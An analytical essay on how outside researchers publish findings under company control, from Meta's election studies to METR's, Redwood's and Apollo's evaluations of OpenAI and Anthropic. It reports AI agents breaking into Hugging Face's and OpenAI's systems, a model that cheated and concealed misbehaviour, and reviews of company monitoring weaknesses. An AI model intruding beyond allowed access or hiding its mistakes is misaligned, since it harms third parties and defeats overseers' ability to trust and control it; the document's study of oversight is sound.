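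Bagchi and colleagues worried that a company could change its algorithm to influence research if it knew that researchers were studying it. They did not claim that Meta had made its changes for this purpose, and preventing unrest after an election was reason enough to make them. The academics had registered their plans, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm, and the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. Meta had studied some of them internally. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* describes changes to Facebook groups that the company dropped after an internal study found that they reduced harm but slowed the groups' growth too much.

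A policy change also cut short the project's experiment on political advertising. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users in samples of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and found no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates. The team had planned to continue into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped showing political ads to anyone after the vote, so there were none left to remove. Allcott and colleagues explained this in the paper and limited their conclusions to the six weeks before the election. Readers of the chronological-feed paper needed the same kind of explanation, and a dated list of the feed changes would have provided it without exposing any user's data.

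An archive at the University of Michigan holds data from the project with users' identities removed, and academics can apply to use the data to validate the findings or study elections. But repeating an analysis will not reveal a change to the feed if the data contain no record of the change. Bagchi and colleagues could make their criticism only because Meta had released a different dataset, which it had not updated since 2022.

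### Delays and missing papers

At the launch in August 2020, Facebook said that no findings would appear before the middle of 2021, as NDTV's *Facebook Partners With External Researchers to Study Its Impact During U.S. Election* reported. The first four papers came out on 27 July 2023, two years after the team's original target. According to CJR, the lead researchers said that sorting and analysing the data had taken longer than expected, and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 also extended the project. Wagner thought the delay had made Meta less likely to change its platforms in response before the 2024 election.

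He expected 17 papers. Iyer's list, updated in May 2025, includes six, the latest from December 2024. The advertising paper was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026, more than five years after the election. At least seven papers have therefore been published, and up to ten are unaccounted for.

Nothing suggests that Meta blocked the unpublished papers. Large academic projects often shrink, and journals can take years over a paper. But Wagner said in 2023 that some of the later papers were less likely to reflect well on Meta than the first four, so readers have a reason to want them. The terms described in the published papers protect the academics' right to publish but set no deadline. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a missing paper is late, abandoned or held up because Meta has declined to provide data. A public list with the status of each planned paper would settle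 this.

Unlike Betty Dong, the academics had no clause requiring consent to publish, but their access to data was less secure than James Kahn's in the Remune dispute. If Meta had stopped cooperating halfway through, they would have kept an unconditional right to publish, but only what they could still analyse.

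## METR's reports on AI companies: publishing under a non-disclosure agreement

The academics who studied Facebook's effect on the 2020 election could publish whatever they found, but Meta kept the raw data. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has often accepted roughly the opposite terms. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, have let its staff use unreleased models and see internal information. In return, METR has given OpenAI control over what it publishes from that information. METR takes no payment from OpenAI for these assessments, though it accepts free use of the models, so it mainly needs the company for access.

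Some of METR's work requires no contract. *Evaluation reports* lists 11 METR studies from September 2024 to November 2025, eight labeled "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three cover models that anyone can download from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR needed nobody's permission to publish these studies, but it could examine only what the public already had.

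### Three notes on independence

METR published assessments of three OpenAI models: GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Each included a "note on independence" and a footnote about OpenAI's rights. The basic terms were the same for all three. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve each post because the company had shared sensitive information.

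Formally, this was a veto over the whole text, but METR described a milder practice in its November footnote. It had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the reviewers would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety or risk. It said it had not changed any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or made any other change it considered problematic. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

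METR repeated this footnote almost word for word for GPT-5.6 Sol, with two small changes. It called the November arrangement a "pilot" and in June called the new one an "evaluation", although it still mentioned prototyping. It also replaced "access that is now public" with "information that is now public". The older phrase clearly covers METR's test of an unreleased model once OpenAI has released the model and anyone can repeat the test. The newer phrase might not, because METR's result is not public information until somebody publishes it. METR may not have intended a different meaning, but readers who have only a paraphrase of the contract cannot tell.

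In a comment on the online forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed three redactions OpenAI had made for GPT-5: details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August 2025. Sato said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

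The checklist, a set of questions to OpenAI about matters METR could not test itself, was part of METR's evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that its results were not misleading. Removing the exact wording may have left the conclusion unchanged, but it made the conclusion harder to check. Readers cannot judge how far to rely on an assurance without knowing exactly what the company promised. Sato's comment covered only the conclusions, but a materiality statement, in which the assessor tells readers whether redactions matter, should therefore also cover readers' ability to check those conclusions.

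In November METR published a table summarising OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR said that OpenAI had supplied some further details and that it had not verified any of the statements. For one assumption, about how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, METR could say only that OpenAI had shared related confidential information. METR had based its estimate on a guess that OpenAI might have equally capable models in internal use 60 days before releasing them. It reported that OpenAI's information made it more confident that its final estimate was cautious enough. It did not publish the reasons, and OpenAI could have blocked the statement about its confidence as well.

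OpenAI does not seem to have used its rights to cause long delays. METR published the GPT-5 report six days after sending the interim version, and the November report five days after sending a preliminary one. By comparison, Betty Dong's accepted paper on Synthroid was delayed for more than two years. But the short timetable would have left METR little time to contest a cut.

### An informal understanding and a legal right

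Suppose METR concludes that a model tends to hide its mistakes, and the only evidence is OpenAI's internal incident log. Under the informal understanding, OpenAI's reviewers would remove confidential details from the log but keep the conclusion, whereas the contract would let them remove both. METR could complain publicly that OpenAI had broken the understanding, but the NDA might prevent it from explaining what the dispute was about.

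The understanding also depends on the people who reached it. In the Synthroid case, the University of California's legal advice reversed after a new lawyer took over. OpenAI could appoint a new head of legal affairs, or the current one could become more cautious before a sale of shares. METR would then have no written promise to show in response to OpenAI's signed contract.

Even a review confined to trade secrets can affect a conclusion about risk. A person familiar with past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an assessor from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a contract allows a company to block a conclusion by refusing to let the assessor publish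 a confidential fact that the conclusion depends on.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI respected the understanding. METR volunteered the unflattering fact that OpenAI had a legal right to block its conclusions, which makes its statement that OpenAI did not use that right easier to believe. METR also reported in the GPT-5.6 Sol post that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, based partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared. But all three assessments were broadly reassuring about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI had little reason to block them. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would respect the understanding if an assessment were seriously damaging.

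METR's notes are still much more candid than most papers on drug trials, which seldom mention that the sponsor could restrict publication.

### The Hugging Face report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate what the agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August, after six days in OpenAI's offices.

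According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The researchers and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to tell readers about each redaction.

Several of these redactions are visible in the text. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the researchers paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures about the transcripts, part of one agent's name, and some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model behind most of the activity. The missing context about the model probably matters most to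 readers, because a model's training may help explain its behaviour.

The first page carries a materiality statement, which METR calls a "redaction summary statement". In it, the researchers assure readers that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the researchers describe it at all, they would have used this statement to tell readers that a serious gap existed. This works only if the company cannot edit the statement. The statement also covers only what the researchers considered important to their own conclusions, and an outsider might have drawn a different conclusion from the missing material.

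OpenAI had less to redact because it had control over the investigation's scope. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how good the company's own investigation and planned remedies were, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The period under study ended on 13 July, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after that.

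Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, openly criticized these limits. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, he argued that the investigation had covered only a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. OpenAI had not allowed the researchers to investigate the intrusion, so they had no findings on it to redact. The researchers could still list the excluded questions, so readers know what no outsider has examined.

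OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers responded with "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", whereas METR had told readers in June that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol post led to no change of tone. The edits may have been minor, and some probably made a long, complicated document easier to follow. But moving a finding from the first page to the fortieth can change what journalists report, even if the wording stays the same. A materiality statement about redacted information does not cover that kind of change, and readers have no earlier draft to compare.

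Showing OpenAI the drafts made the report more accurate than it would have been if the researchers had published after their first visit without consulting the company. They had expected to spend two days on the premises. In their first draft, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and the company invited them back. In their second, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. Cotra said their view of the incident changed in big ways over the six days, and they understood some important points only on the last day.

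OpenAI released its own 38-page report at the same time as METR's 91-page report. OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation, but METR's researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication or checked its claims. OpenAI could therefore write its report knowing what METR had found, while METR could not respond to OpenAI's report in its own.

### Restraint by assessors who want to be invited back

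A footnote in the Hugging Face report describes pressure from outside the contract. METR explained that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. The researchers also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. Both concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

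Unlike Nancy Olivieri, whom Apotex had threatened with legal action, METR and Redwood had received no legal threats. The researchers worried about losing their own invitations, and also that a harsh report about OpenAI might lead a developer that had never worked with them to keep its own incidents private.

An assessor with no selfish motive might still soften a report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that blunt wording would make a report worth 12 units to the public instead of 10, and that the assessor expects to write four more reports on the same company, each worth 10. The future reports are worth 40 in total, so a 5% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 2 units, equal to the gain from blunt wording. If bluntness raises the chance of exclusion by more than 5 percentage points, an assessor who cares only about informing the public will choose the softer wording.

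This calculation leaves out how readers respond. Once they know that assessors soften their reports, they will trust a mild report less, and every later report will be worth less than 10. METR acknowledges the problem in a footnote, but readers still can't tell how far to correct for it, because they don't know which sentences the researchers would have written differently about a company they did not expect to work with again.

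An assessor with complete control over the text may still need access next year, so a right to publish would not remove this pressure. A company would weaken the pressure more by promising access for several reports in advance, whatever the first one found.

### Two reviews of monitoring systems

In 2026 METR staff also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, testing the systems each company uses to monitor its own AI agents. The two exercises were similar in length and purpose, but the public learned more about the one at Anthropic.

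| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | One from METR, for three weeks | One each from METR and Redwood, for three weeks |
| Private report to the company | 26 pages | 61 pages |
| First public account | Short post, March 2026 | Broad summary, 22 October 2026 |
| More detailed public findings | May 2026 | None listed by 5 November 2026 |
| What readers learned about redactions | In May, that METR had noted any that were important to its conclusions | That the assessors could not independently disclose them |

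METR (2026) announced the Anthropic review in a few paragraphs. David Rein of METR carried out the review and gave his full report to Anthropic, while only some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. Such a restriction protects secrets but makes it harder for an organisation to check its own work, because few people there can compare a public claim with the evidence.

METR published the more detailed findings two months later in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies and quoted Rein's judgements at length, including some that were critical of Anthropic. Such a delay is easy to defend when a report describes security weaknesses, since the company can repair them before the details become public. Although the outcome was more open, the comparison does not show that the contract was better, because METR did not explain what rights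 Anthropic had over the text.

The OpenAI review ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, and METR and Redwood published their summary about ten weeks after it ended. CNA reported that they had agreed to publish only a broad summary and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. They told readers about this restriction, which was better than hiding it, but readers still could not tell whether OpenAI had cut anything or how important any cuts were.

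The Hugging Face investigation involved the same two nonprofits and company and took place partly during the same weeks, but its authors could tell readers whether important material was missing. The two sides seem to have negotiated each project separately, since a fixed policy at METR or OpenAI would have applied to both. In October OpenAI told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let assessors disclose whether it had made major redactions. The Hugging Face report fits that description, but the monitoring review published the same month does not. OpenAI may have adopted the practice after agreeing to the terms of the review in the summer.

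METR and Redwood said the summary was limited because the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency about OpenAI's monitoring, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. They expected more transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI signed new agreements with METR and three other assessors in November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A review can be useful even if nobody outside the company reads it, because the company can fix what the assessors find. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

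METR gave readers much more information in another review of Anthropic from March 2026. This one assessed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, which METR received unredacted. METR (2026) published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a revised version dated 3 March. It recommended the first, which covered the report as METR had originally received it, and included an appendix on how the two reviews differed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on Anthropic's redactions for the public version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it criticised the company's reasoning in several places.

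This format makes edits easier to detect. Anthropic publishes a document under its own name, and METR comments on it. Readers can compare METR's two reviews to see what changed after Anthropic revised its report. The Hugging Face report could have included a similar appendix listing the main edits made after OpenAI's feedback, without revealing any trade secrets.

### The case for these terms and the case against

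METR's main argument is that assessors learn more if companies can share technical details without fear of disclosure. A developer will not show outsiders a confidential training method if it expects them to publish it. METR therefore considers it reasonable for companies to check reports for accidental disclosures. It also wants to work out how outside assessment should operate before adding the complications of formal oversight.

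The Hugging Face case considerably strengthens this argument. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, complained afterwards that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. If METR and Redwood had refused OpenAI's terms, the public might have received only the company's 38 pages, and nobody independent would have read the transcripts.

Critics think the companies gain too much from the exchange. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that assessors know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The developer also gains credibility by letting outsiders in. OpenAI included a section on METR's evaluation in GPT-5's system card, the report on a model's tests and risks that a developer publishes at release. Readers could easily mistake an outside test for the kind of accountability that METR said it was not providing.

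The critics' argument becomes stronger as these arrangements become routine. A veto is easier to accept in a first experiment, when neither side knows what a report will contain. By June 2026 OpenAI had read at least two METR reports under these terms and, according to METR, had not needed to block a conclusion in either. OpenAI would have given up little by writing the informal understanding into the contract, with its rights limited to listed kinds of confidential information and a statement that it could not block a conclusion. METR has not said whether it asked for this.

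Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disagrees that trade secrets make AI a special case. She pointed out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison is a good answer to the claim that confidentiality and outside scrutiny cannot coexist. But aviation and nuclear regulators can demand access by law, and they keep it even if they write a harsh report. METR has to ask for access each time, and better redaction clauses would not change that.

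## Outside assessors inside AI companies: the publication terms of late 2026

METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI in the spring and summer of 2026 were one-off arrangements, each with different terms for publishing the results. In September both companies promised to host embedded assessors, who work inside a developer's offices or systems and can see internal material, and said these assessors should control their own findings. Over the next two months, the companies and the assessors negotiated how much of that control the agreements would provide.

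### The promises of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. He committed Anthropic to hosting outside assessors whether or not its competitors did the same. According to Reuters, he said the assessors should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to give assessors "employee-like access". Within days OpenAI said they should also have "editorial independence".

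Either phrase would rule out a veto like the one in Betty Dong's Synthroid contract, but neither settles exactly what an assessor can publish. Amodei referred to "key findings", which may not include the evidence behind them. An assessor with editorial independence can choose its own words and still have a paragraph redacted. OpenAI allowed for this in September, when it added that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. It also wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing began.

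This was still a large step for OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside assessors' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decided what readers of those cards learned. METR published its own posts about OpenAI's models, but OpenAI had to approve them.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which represents outside assessors and has no connection with the developers' Frontier Model Forum, set its own minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control over the publication of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation also affects publication. METR had admitted that its wish to be invited back influenced how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack.

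A letter gives assessors some bargaining power if they all refuse to work on worse terms. But the companies choose their assessors, and a group that refuses such terms can lose the work to one that accepts them.

At the end of September, President Trump and several technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment among its four safety measures. The accord doesn't specify how the assessments should work, so a company could comply and still keep a veto over publication of the findings.

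### What the companies wanted in October

The promises met resistance within the companies almost at once. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what assessors could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some assessors seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Both sources were anonymous, so the companies' on-the-record replies are a better guide to what the companies wanted.

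OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. That denial left open whether it sought approval rights over parts of them, which could include the most important passages. OpenAI also said its practice was to let assessors disclose major redactions, but that did not settle who would decide which redactions were major.

Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that assessors it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. With new assessors, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the assessors learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company.

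There is some case for giving newcomers different terms, because they are more likely to misread a test result or publish a secret without recognising it, but rights to comment and redact already cover both risks. Requiring Anthropic's approval to publish also affects the assessors least able to resist it. A small firm on its first contract has no record of published reports to cite if Anthropic refuses consent, and it has a strong incentive to write a first report that will earn it better terms. A favourable report from a newcomer therefore deserves less weight than the same report from METR, if readers can find out which terms applied.

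The companies also worried, more practically, that assessors working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the assessors work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR later reached agreements with both companies, so any such ban must apply to individuals rather than whole organisations. A ban on whole organisations would have made comparisons between companies much harder to publish.

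CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that over the summer, OpenAI's staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. Measures like these are generally a better way to protect secrets than control over the text, because secrets that stay in the building don't need to be redacted. The drawback is that an employee may say less to an assessor if a colleague is listening.

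### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited material, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

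Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian account of the announcement, adds that these categories are narrow and set in advance, and that Anthropic's employees may share almost everything else with the assessors. Setting the categories in advance is the most useful part of the arrangement, because if Anthropic wants to remove a paragraph about a failed safety test, it has to say which category the paragraph belongs to.

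Of the three categories, privileged information is probably the easiest to apply broadly. It usually means confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, which courts normally cannot force the company to disclose. Companies often ask lawyers to direct the investigation of a serious incident, partly so that the findings will be privileged. If Anthropic did this after one of its models broke into someone else's systems, it might be able to keep much of the best evidence out of METR's report while staying within the agreed list.

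METR has the best terms of any assessor Anthropic has announced. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic is also in contact with Accenture, Faculty, SecureBio and Hugging Face, and will divide assessors into three tiers according to their access and whether they need permission to publish. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, was the first embedded assessor Anthropic named, in September. In October, Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that assessors are useful only if people can trust their reports. Whether readers can trust Faculty's reports will depend largely on its tier.

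### A heavily redacted report

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work had begun well before the September pledges, and Anthropic said it was separate from the new programme. It is still the best available example of a company allowing an assessor to publish a conclusion but removing much of the evidence for it.

METR concluded from about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviews with employees that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration. But Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't tell which ones METR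 considered or how it ruled them out.

METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Some of METR's staff disagreed with one another, and the redacted material might have helped outsiders decide whom to believe.

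Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the redactions were made because the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and because publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was warning about.

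The second reason is serious and would apply even if Anthropic had no interest in profit. The conclusion was also awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, yet Anthropic let METR publish it. This suggests that Anthropic used its power over the text to protect secrets rather than to hide bad news. But outsiders have to take the company's word for it, since only Anthropic and METR know what the missing passages contained.

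Anthropic probably could not make the same redactions under its October agreement. An analysis of research bottlenecks is neither customer data nor privileged information, and only some of it is likely to concern model architecture. But CNA describes these three categories as examples, so the full list may include another that covers it. The first report from the new programme should make this clearer, but METR had not listed one by 23 November.

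### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four will study whether OpenAI's models behave as their developers intend and whether its safeguards work. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI said the assessors could publish their findings after it redacted confidential information. The agreements' other terms vary.

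METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. They have agreed only provisionally to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

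Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour after training. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the announcements at length, reports that Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders cannot test those models independently, so the restriction withholds some results that readers could not get any other way. If OpenAI's tests missed a serious fault in a model that it never released, Transluce might find the gap and have to keep it private.

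Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has the loosest commitment to publish. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The arrangement is closer to a technical service than to a public assessment. It may well make the models safer, but the absence of bad news from Goodfire is no reason to think they are safe.

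The table compares these terms with Anthropic's. The parties have summarised the terms in announcements and statements to journalists, but the contracts may contain exceptions that the summaries omit.

| Agreement | Who controls the text | What the company can keep out | Disclosure of redactions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR, without prior approval | Predefined categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some architecture details | No term reported | None reported |
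| Anthropic and assessors new to it | Anthropic can approve or refuse | Anything, by refusing approval | No term reported | None reported |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Unsettled in October | Unsettled in October | Unsettled in October | Unsettled in October |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Apollo, after redactions | Confidential information, including evidence; employees' statements that lack attestation or independent proof | Allowed, including the effect on conclusions and on readers' ability to assess them | Two reports promised, no date reported |
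| OpenAI and METR | METR, after redactions | Confidential information | Major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice | None reported |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce, after redactions | Confidential information; results on internal-only models | Major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice | None reported |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Goodfire, after redactions | Confidential information | Major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice | "As the collaboration progresses" |

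The last column is the weakest. As with the Facebook election studies, readers cannot tell when a report is late. Apollo comes closest to guaranteed publication, because it has promised two reports whatever it finds. If it works at OpenAI for four months from the announcement, it will finish in about mid-March 2027, but it has not said how soon the reports will follow.

### What Apollo can and cannot publish

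Apollo published the most detailed terms, which future assessors may copy. A team of six will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. One report will cover training incentives, and the other will cover testing, internal use and detection. Each will set out the methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess.

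OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR had only an "informal understanding" to this effect in 2025, whereas it is now an announced term. The word "simply" limits the protection, because a damaging finding usually rests on internal records, which are usually confidential, so OpenAI will seldom need another reason to ask for a redaction. The term helps Apollo most when OpenAI wants to remove a conclusion that reveals no technical detail, such as "one stage of training rewarded the model for concealing errors".

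Apollo's terms protect evidence much less, because they expressly let OpenAI redact the evidence behind a conclusion. In that example, OpenAI could leave the sentence about concealed errors in the report and remove the training records that support it. Readers would then have a conclusion they could not check, as with METR's November study. However, Apollo is allowed to explain how a redaction affects both its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which permits a fuller materiality statement than the one in METR's Hugging Face report.

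Separate rules cover what employees say. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it slowed training. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it has no access to those records, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

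The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer can be wrong about what another team did or describe a problem that somebody has since fixed. An attestation also commits the company, unlike an anonymous remark, and a false attestation would at least be embarrassing.

But when no document confirms an employee's testimony, the rule lets OpenAI decide whether that testimony becomes public. Such testimony will often be the most valuable, because staff know things that nobody has written down. OpenAI's lawyers also have good reason to refuse, because a formal admission to Apollo could become evidence in a lawsuit. ITPro reports that California sued the company the same week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" of its AI systems.

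Requesting an attestation can also expose Apollo's sources. Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and because only a limited number of employees may speak to Apollo freely, OpenAI could often guess who said it.

The right to report a refusal is the main safeguard, but a refusal is weaker evidence of a damaging finding if OpenAI often refuses harmless requests too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assessors request 100 attestations, that ten would confirm something damaging, and that OpenAI declines all ten. If its lawyers also decline 18 of the 90 harmless requests out of caution, each of the 28 refusals has a 36% chance of concealing something damaging. If they decline 45 of the harmless requests, the chance falls to 18%. Apollo could counter this by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received. Naming the subject of each refusal would help even more,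 but the announced terms don't specify whether Apollo may do so.

### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Several people who had worked on safety at OpenAI thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded assessment would achieve its aims only if assessors really had an employee's level of access, and that OpenAI was quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching assessors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's promise, and said nobody had a good answer.

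Both men had lost their jobs at the company they were criticising, which may have influenced their views, but others without that grievance made the same points. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the staff's internal messaging system. If an OpenAI employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

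Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The article also objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. There is no obvious reason why the right to disclose a redaction should vary between assessors, although different questions do call for different access.

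These complaints are mostly about access, but limits on access also limit what Apollo can publish, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo could disclose those limits by listing the people it asked to meet but could not. thezvi adds that OpenAI had fired the three researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that decision was justified, an employee who knows about it will think carefully before telling an assessor anything the rules don't clearly allow.

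OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use.

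This is a fair defence of a pilot, since no law required OpenAI to admit anyone and the three assessors other than Goodfire have agreed to examine questions whose answers could embarrass the company. But it does little to justify the gap between the agreements and the pledge. Altman had offered employee-like access without mentioning a trial period, and an employee can read Slack and speak to a colleague without telling the legal department.

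### The GovAI proposal

Researchers at GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, and their co-authors recommend a fuller arrangement in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Assessors would have a continuous presence inside each developer, and a detailed public report would appear at least every quarter. Each report would cover the scope of the work, the findings and the evidence for them, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer had not yet acted on.

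The developer would see each report in advance and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The assessor would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The assessor would also state whether any redactions were material to the conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepted.

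Apollo's terms on redactions are similar, and in one respect better. Charnock and colleagues ask whether a redaction matters to the conclusions, whereas Apollo can also say whether the redaction stops readers from checking those conclusions. METR's November study shows why this difference matters.

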